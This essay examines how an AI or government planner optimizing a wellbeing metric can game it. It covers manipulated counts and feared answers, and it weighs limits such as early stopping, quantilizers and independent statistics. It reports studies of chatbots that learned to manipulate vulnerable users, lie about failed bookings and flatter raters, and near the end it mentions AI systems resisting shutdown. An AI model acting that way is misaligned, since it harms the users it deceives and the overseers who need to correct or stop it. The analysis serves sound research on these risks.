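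Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit. Even when only 2 percent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit, it learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and to encourage only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. After filtering, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

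The researchers wrote these users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are, but it does show how little of the harm might appear in an average. If 2 percent of a population became 3 points worse off, average life satisfaction would fall by 0.06 points, about as much as Deaton expected from the financial crisis. Even that drop would appear only if the victims reported being worse off, and the users in this experiment gave the chatbot good ratings.

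Real people seem to like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, and that participants in two experiments rated the flattering answers higher and trusted them more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on a learned reward increases flattery when flattering answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers.

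Whether they are depends on whom companies ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) examined three collections of human judgments and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, people on an open comparison site preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators in a five-country project on diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

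*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of approval with wellbeing. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for a few minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the more eager versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the less eager ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, yet people with the more eager versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship. After a month, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional or social health.

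A planner that went by first impressions would choose the warm chatbot and expect an improvement that never came. (The comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, so it doesn't show that people would have done as well without either.)

### When a change of mind is an improvement

Some changes in what people want are good for them. People recovering from an addiction want different things than they used to, and a girl who goes to school may come to want more than her village offers and report lower satisfaction as a result. A ban on changing preferences would prohibit education and therapy as well as propaganda.

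Carroll and colleagues propose to accept an influence only if every set of standards the person could come to hold would prefer it to doing nothing. Teaching somebody to read is acceptable if no version of that person would rather be illiterate. Converting Bob is not, because his original standards reject it. The rule is so strict that in several of their examples it permits only inaction. It also becomes stricter as the planner's control grows. If a planner could make people despise reading, the rule would forbid it to offer them literacy classes.

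Satisfaction scores alone cannot determine whether a system's influence on someone is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores could also come from a case where the influence looks desirable. If the system had persuaded Bob to take up running, which he hated at first and later loved, the scores could be exactly the same, and most people would call the change an improvement.

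An observer could distinguish the two by how the change came about and whether it lasts when conditions change. Elster thought adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available, while preferences formed through learning and experience tend to stay. If villagers who said they needed no doctor use a new clinic as soon as it opens, their earlier contentment was probably adaptation. Another test is to tell people how somebody influenced them and ask whether they still approve. Neither test is conclusive, since an addict may never stop defending a habit. Both also require somebody free to open the clinic or tell people the truth, and a planner with enough control can prevent that.

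### Changing who is counted

In a town of 100 people, 90 rate their lives at 7 and 10 rate theirs at 2, so the average is 6.5. If the ten unhappy people disappear from the survey, the average rises to 7.0 with nobody better off. If the planner instead raises all ten from 2 to 7, the average also rises to 7.0. The metric therefore gives the same result whether the planner removes the unhappy people or improves their lives.

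Removing a share s of the population raises the average by s / (1 − s) times the gap between the original average and the average among the people removed. Here that is one-ninth of 4.5, or 0.5. The planner might expel these people, imprison them where the survey doesn't go, or let them die.

Maximizing the total instead of the average would remove this incentive, since the total falls from 650 to 630. But it would reward adding people whose lives score barely above zero. A better safeguard is to follow the same 100 people wherever they go. Ten missing answers are then visible, although someone must still decide how to score a person who has died.

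The best-known dispute of this kind is over Cuba's infant mortality rate, which counts deaths before the first birthday per 1,000 live births. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018), in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, argue that manipulated data exaggerate the country's achievement. Cuban doctors have targets and face penalties for missing them. If a baby dies soon after birth, a doctor can record the death as having happened before birth, which removes the baby from the rate. With 1,000 live births and 10 deaths, relabelling four deaths this way lowers the rate from 10 to about 6.

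The evidence for relabelling is the ratio of late fetal deaths to deaths in the first week of life. In other countries with data, this ratio ranges from 1.04 to 3.03, according to research that Berdine and colleagues cite. In Cuba it was about 6. Reclassifying enough deaths to bring Cuba's ratio into the normal range would raise its infant mortality rate from the official 5.8 to between about 7.5 and 11. Relabelling one kind of death as the other would not change a combined count of both.

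They also argue that doctors pressed women with risky pregnancies to have abortions, which would keep some of the deaths that were most likely out of the count. They had no direct count of these abortions, so they illustrated the possible effect by assuming that 5 percent of abortions were pressured. Unlike relabelling a death on a form, this would require control over the patient.

A reply, *The virtues of repression*, argues that Cuba's health indicators are excellent by global standards even after the suggested corrections. That seems right, since a rate of 11 would still be low for a poor country, but it doesn't show how much credit the government deserves. In *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality*, Bologna Pavlik and Geloso (2018) used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the revolution. They found that infant mortality at first rose relative to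 this estimate and later partly returned to trend. Geloso is an author of both critical papers, so they are not independent.

In a passage quoted by Econlib, the 2018 paper also argues that a central planner can put more into health than people would choose, at the expense of other things they want. Cuba devoted 11.1 percent of GDP to health care. This objection would hold even if every figure were accurate. It is Neth's problem of omitted goods, with a planner powerful enough to impose the tradeoff.

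### Changing what people dare to say

A planner can also raise its scores by making honest answers dangerous. Political scientists estimate the effect with list experiments. They give a random half of respondents a short list of items, such as political figures, and ask how many they support, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus the sensitive item. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who support that item, without requiring anyone to reveal their own opinion of it.

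In January 2015, Russians shown a list of figures without Vladimir Putin supported 1.11 of them on average, while those shown the list with Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 puts Putin's support at 81 percent, about 5 points below ordinary polls at the time, according to IStories' *Why the Discussion of Putin’s Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024). In *Is Putin’s popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues concluded from several such experiments that his support was about 80 percent and largely sincere.

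If answers have a standard deviation of 0.9 and each group has 800 people, the method's estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 2 for asking all 1,600 directly. Longer lists also seem to lower the count for reasons unrelated to fear. To check this, the researchers tried a list with Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no reason to fear discussing. The list estimate of his support was nine points below the 60 percent who expressed it directly, according to a memo published by the academic network PONARS Eurasia.

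In experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, Putin appeared 10 to 20 points less popular than in the polls, but Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) warn in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that much of this gap may be artificial.

The gaps in China look larger. Direct surveys there usually find that more than 90 percent of people trust or support the national government. Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites one early list experiment that came only 4 points below the direct figure and four later ones that put support for the national leaders or central government between 62 and 77 percent. If these lists lowered the count by nine points, as Castro's did, most of them would still show a sizeable gap. Respondents may also have distrusted the promise of anonymity, in which case true support would be lower still.

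These experiments concern political support, and people probably have less to fear from saying they are unhappy with their lives. That could change if a government staked its reputation on a happiness index. Complaining about one's life would then mean criticizing the government, and the average could rise because people had become more careful in their answers.

Fear and sincere opinion are also hard to separate over time. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues told some Russians that Putin was less popular than they might think, and support for him fell in both the list answers and the direct ones, which suggests that some people changed their minds. A government that controls the published figures can therefore make itself more popular by publishing a false number, and later surveys will partly confirm that number.

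### Less gaming and fewer checks

Control reduces some kinds of gaming by the people measured. Automatic monitors made it harder for Chinese officials to understate air pollution, and a government with access to everybody's bank and school records doesn't have to ask a poor family whether it owns a television. But whoever runs such a database can change all the records at once. Faking a poverty score in Colombia required somebody to falsify a family's answers, while changing one formula in a central register could make a million families look less poor.

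Outsiders have more trouble telling whether a metric's improvement is real when the planner controls the people being measured. Suppose that half of all large rises in a satisfaction index are real and half are manipulated, and that an independent health indicator improves in 90 percent of the real cases and 20 percent of the manipulated ones. If both measures improve, the probability that the rise is real is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent. If the planner can also raise the health indicator, so that it improves in 90 percent of the manipulated cases too, the probability falls back to 50 percent, and agreement between the two measures is no longer evidence that the rise is real.

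Most of the failures described so far were discovered because somebody had a measurement that the people under suspicion did not control, such as night-time lights or satellite readings of pollution. The planner may need such measurements as much as its critics do. A ruler who has made it dangerous to complain could try a list experiment to find out whether people are content. But it would work only if people believed that nobody could trace their answers, and a government that can monitor everything else will have trouble convincing them of that.

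## Limits on how hard a metric is pursued

A planner that stops pursuing a welfare metric in time could keep much of the benefit. In Neth's example, the society that starts at (3, 3) would reach a welfare of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64, if the planner stopped before trading away any freedom. But the planner cannot measure freedom, so it needs some other sign of when to stop.

### Stopping early

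*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that needs only the metric and an upper limit on how wrong it is. The paper represents each policy as a point in a space, based on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The metric and the goal are directions in that space, and the angle between them measures how wrong the metric is. At 0 degrees the metric ranks all policies correctly, and at 90 degrees it gives no guidance about the goal.

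The planner begins by moving straight in the metric's direction, which also improves the goal if θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches the edge of what is possible and has to slide along it. The metric still rises, though more slowly, and the goal may fall. The rule is to stop as soon as

gain in the metric per unit of distance < sin θ × the fastest possible gain.

In Neth's example, the metric is x and true value is x + y, so θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is about 0.71. From (3, 3), satisfaction rises at the full rate until the planner reaches (3.58, 3). Beyond that, each unit of distance would add only about 0.55 to satisfaction, so the planner stops there, with welfare at 6.58. If it had wrongly believed θ was 10 degrees, it would have continued to about (4.09, 1.58), where welfare is 5.67, lower than at the start.

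Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated goals and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, and in none with the rule and the correct angle. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule prevents a decline for every goal within the angle, and most of those goals would still have improved after the point where the planner has to stop. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

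If the true angle is larger than the planner assumed, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Experts could estimate the angle by judging a sample of outcomes directly, but they would disagree in their judgments of a country's welfare. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar problem for any such limit, since somebody has to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk.

Early stopping works against extremal Goodhart because the harmful steps come late, after the easy gains have run out. But manipulation can come before the gains slow. Dropping Gallup's political questions raised the average answer to its well-being question by 0.6 while changing almost nothing else, so a planner watching for slowing gains would mistake the increase for excellent early progress.

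### Choosing at random among good policies

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, which she called a *quantilizer*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top few percent.

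Suppose a ministry lists 1,000 policies of the kind governments usually consider. The metric is accurate for 999 of them, whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. The remaining policy scores highest but would lower welfare by 100.

| The planner picks at random from | Chance of the disaster | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| The top 100 | 1% | 0.7 |
| The top 10 | 10% | −7.6 |
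| The top scorer only | 100% | −100 |

Picking at random from the top tenth makes any policy at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking from the full list, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as large. The planner doesn't need to know which policy is the disaster, but it does need some idea of how bad a disaster could be. If the harm from this one were 1,000 instead of 100, even a random choice from the top 100 would be worse than ignoring the metric.

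Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee exactly. True value is the score plus an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part averages at least −k over the list and is never positive, a choice from the top fraction q has an expected true value of at least

the average score of that fraction − k / q.

In the example k is about 0.1 and q is 0.1, so the deduction is about 1. The guarantee weakens if the unmeasured part can be positive, and disappears if it has no upper limit. For example, a low-scoring policy with an unmeasured benefit of 100 would cancel the disaster in the average. The list would then look harmless, but a choice from the top 100 would be as dangerous as before.

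Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, with human demonstrations as the list. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line, but its metric was how far to the right it was, so a maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers beat maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the task with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. For a government, imitation would mean choosing policies much as it does now, so the experiments are only weak evidence that quantilizing would improve on current practice.

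The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. A ministry that takes a 1 percent risk of disaster in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers behave poorly.

Marklund and colleagues prove that moderate pursuit of a metric can beat both ignoring it and maximizing it, and call this Goldilocks' law. Their planner picks its policy at random, using the probabilities P that maximize

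λ × expected score − the divergence of P from P₀.

P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from their other theorem, and λ is the optimization pressure. Each extra point of expected score multiplies a policy's probability by about 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 10. For any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, some metric containing that amount does better than P₀ at some λ above zero. Under the conditions of the earlier theorem, pursuing such a metric without limit leads to catastrophe.

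The proof establishes that a suitable metric and λ exist but doesn't identify them, and average life satisfaction may not be such a metric. The safe range can also be narrow. In the example of 1,000 policies, expected welfare is highest, at 0.9, when the planner chooses from about the top 200, and narrowing the choice to the top 50 eliminates the gain.

Limiting a planner to policies that governments have seriously considered protects well against extremes that only a very wide search would find, such as drugging the population. It protects less well against manipulated figures, because governments have often considered manipulating them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses agents whose observed reward is false in some states, and finds that choosing at random among high-scoring states loses little if few states are corrupted. If 5 policies on a list of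 1,000 falsify the welfare survey and score highest, a random choice from the top 100 has a 95 percent chance of picking one that doesn't falsify it, but if 100 policies do so, that chance falls to zero.

### Aiming for enough

A government could tell its planner to raise average life satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.5 and then stop. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends such limits where the damage comes from pursuing a metric too hard. For example, salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a set figure have less reason to pester customers than salespeople who compete for the highest figure. In Neth's example, the society at (3, 3) can reach a satisfaction target of 3.5 without losing any freedom, but it loses most of its freedom if the target is 4.2. The planner would have to know roughly where raising satisfaction starts to reduce freedom, which again it cannot measure.

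Manheim warns that limits tend to turn into targets. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. People may also become complacent once they reach a target, even if they could easily do more.

Setting a sufficient level as the target also doesn't restrict how the planner reaches it. MIRI mentions the objection that a planner with a modest aim might build a maximizer to achieve it, because maximizing is a very reliable way of getting enough. More simply, the planner could meet the target at once by dropping the political questions, which would raise the average from 7.0 to about 7.6. English ambulance services also had a sufficient level to reach, and some recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside eight minutes. A sufficient level therefore removes the reason to go to extremes but not the reason to cheat,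 and it gives people near the threshold a particular reason to cheat.

### Changing the metric

The limits described so far keep the metric fixed, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing it as conditions change. For every good, they calculate how much true value one more unit of resources would bring. In Neth's example at (4, 2), a unit spent on freedom brings four times as much value as one spent on satisfaction. The metric should always include the goods with the highest and lowest returns, while the planner holds all the others constant. The planner then keeps moving resources from the good with the lowest return to the good with the highest, and under compactness it reaches the best feasible state.

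Neth objects that this requires the measurements the planner lacked when it settled for a proxy such as GDP or a satisfaction index. Any good might become the most or least valuable at the margin, so the planner has to be able to measure all of them. It also has to know how true value responds to each good, and to hold goods constant even when it may be unable to observe them.

Under Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", the planner pursues the best metric available until things start to get worse, then stops, looks for a better metric and tries again. This requires less information, because the planner needs to know only whether life is getting better or worse, not by how much. For the society that starts at (2, 2), the planner would stop soon after (4, 2), with welfare near 6 instead of 4.25. The method doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the metric may do harm from the first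 step, but it limits the harm.

Unlike Karwowski and colleagues' rule, stopping when things get worse responds to a loss that has already begun, so somebody has to notice the loss quickly. If citizens feel the loss of freedom only years later, the planner may have moved from (4, 2) to (4.2, 0.7) by then, and welfare will have fallen to 4.9. Neth adds that things can get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. A government that stopped a good policy after every recession would do badly. Still, this rule seems the most practical of these limits for public policy, because nobody has to quantify the metric's error in advance.

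Marklund and colleagues suggest a continuous version for AI systems, in which people give feedback while the system acts and the system asks them about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

### More indicators, and less predictable ones

A planner judged on several indicators has less to gain from distorting any one of them. Frey and Gallus add that using several indicators makes distortion easier to detect. When autocracies exaggerate their GDP, for example, they do not exaggerate the parts that outsiders can check.

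Manheim gives another reason to add indicators. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art have no weight, so even a crude measure of them is worth having. In Neth's example, a metric that gave freedom only a quarter of its proper weight still prevented a net loss for the society at (3, 3).

The new indicators must not share the old one's weakness. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating. Adding questions about loneliness and trust to a satisfaction survey will not help much if people are afraid to answer it honestly.

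Manheim also recommends making a metric harder to predict. Its designers can keep it secret, choose some of the weights after the year is over, or pick them at random. Suppose a mayor can falsely raise one of five indicators by 10 points. If the bonus depends on that indicator alone, the fraud is worth 10 points. If a lottery picks one of the five after the year ends, the fraud is worth 2 points on average, while a real improvement of 10 points in all five is still worth 10. These methods mainly defend against adversarial Goodhart, and each has a drawback. People work out a secret metric from what it rewards, as fraudsters do with lending rules. Random weights don't reflect what matters most, and officials may reasonably think a bonus that depends on a lottery is unfair.

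A dashboard doesn't solve the problem of omitted goods, since Neth's argument applies to a set of proxies as much as to one. It can also hide value judgments that an index would make explicit. Suppose a minister approves a plan that raises household incomes by 2 percent and shortens healthy life expectancy by a month. The minister has implicitly judged the extra income to be worth the lost health, but nobody has to state or defend that judgment.

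A capable planner could also undo much of the protection. An AI system might estimate the minister's implicit weights from a few hundred such decisions and then maximize the resulting index. The government would then be pursuing a single target again, even though it had not chosen one.

### Independent statistics and elections

Manheim advises anyone who designs a metric to ask who can alter the data. The obvious safeguard against metric manipulation is a statistical office that the planner cannot dismiss, fund or instruct. Such an office could refuse to drop the political questions. To stop the planner from timing the tax refund to the survey, it would also have to choose the survey week and keep it secret. An independent office offers no protection against extremal failures, because it would correctly report that satisfaction had reached 4.25 in a society with no freedom left.

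There is little evidence that independence works. Martinez found no gap in countries under the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard, but governments that already report honestly may be more willing to sign up to it.

Frey and Stutzer would rather rely on elections than on any index. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy: A Procedural Perspective*, wants wellbeing research to inform democratic debate, without a rule that links its results directly to decisions.

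Debate can expose weak evidence. One study found that a British reform that kept pupils at school for an extra year raised life satisfaction, and another found that it lowered it. Layard and colleagues, who want wellbeing to be the goal of government, included the negative result in their table of key findings. A planner that took its numbers from that table would count longer schooling as a harm, but in a parliament somebody could bring up the other study.

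People also value having a say, which they don't get by reporting their happiness to an official. Stutzer describes an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, some of which chose development projects by direct vote and others through representatives. Both groups chose much the same projects, but people who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice and expected to benefit more.

But votes are also a proxy for welfare, and politicians have long gamed them, as Colombian mayors seem to have done with poverty scores. Voters may reward a government for a recovery it didn't cause, or judge it by official figures it has distorted. An AI planner trained to win votes could learn to flatter voters, as GPT-4o learned to flatter users when their ratings helped train it.

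Elections are more useful for removing a planner than for giving it something to maximize. A voter who senses that freedom is disappearing can vote against the government without measuring freedom or agreeing with anyone on how much it should count. Such a vote is close to the judgment Neth's method needs, but people vote only every few years and for many reasons at once.

### When the planner controls the checks

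If the planner gains control of the statistical office, it can raise recorded satisfaction as fast as it likes, so a rule that stops the planner when gains slow down will never take effect. A planner with a target of 7.5 can record 7.5. That may be less harmful than it sounds, since the planner then has no reason to drug anybody, but it also has no reason to help anybody. Extra indicators lose their value too if the same office produces them all.

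Random choice is more reliable, but only if the list of policies comes from governments that could not falsify their statistics, so that few policies on it involve falsification. A planner that picks at random from the top tenth of the list can then make each of those few at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole list, however much control it has gained since the list was made. But anyone who can rewrite the list, or the rule for choosing from it, can remove this protection.

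Neth's method and elections both fail if nobody can stop the planner. A ruler may cancel an election, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI system to accept a shutdown is probably easier than finding the right metric for every situation.

The limits on the planner's choices work without anybody stepping in later, but somebody has to build them in beforehand and know that the planner follows them. The outside checks require people who can find out what is happening and have the power to act on it. A government that intends to give a planner more control therefore has good reason to set up both first. For example, while the planner still needs parliament's approval for its budget, parliament can insist on a survey that the planner doesn't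 run.
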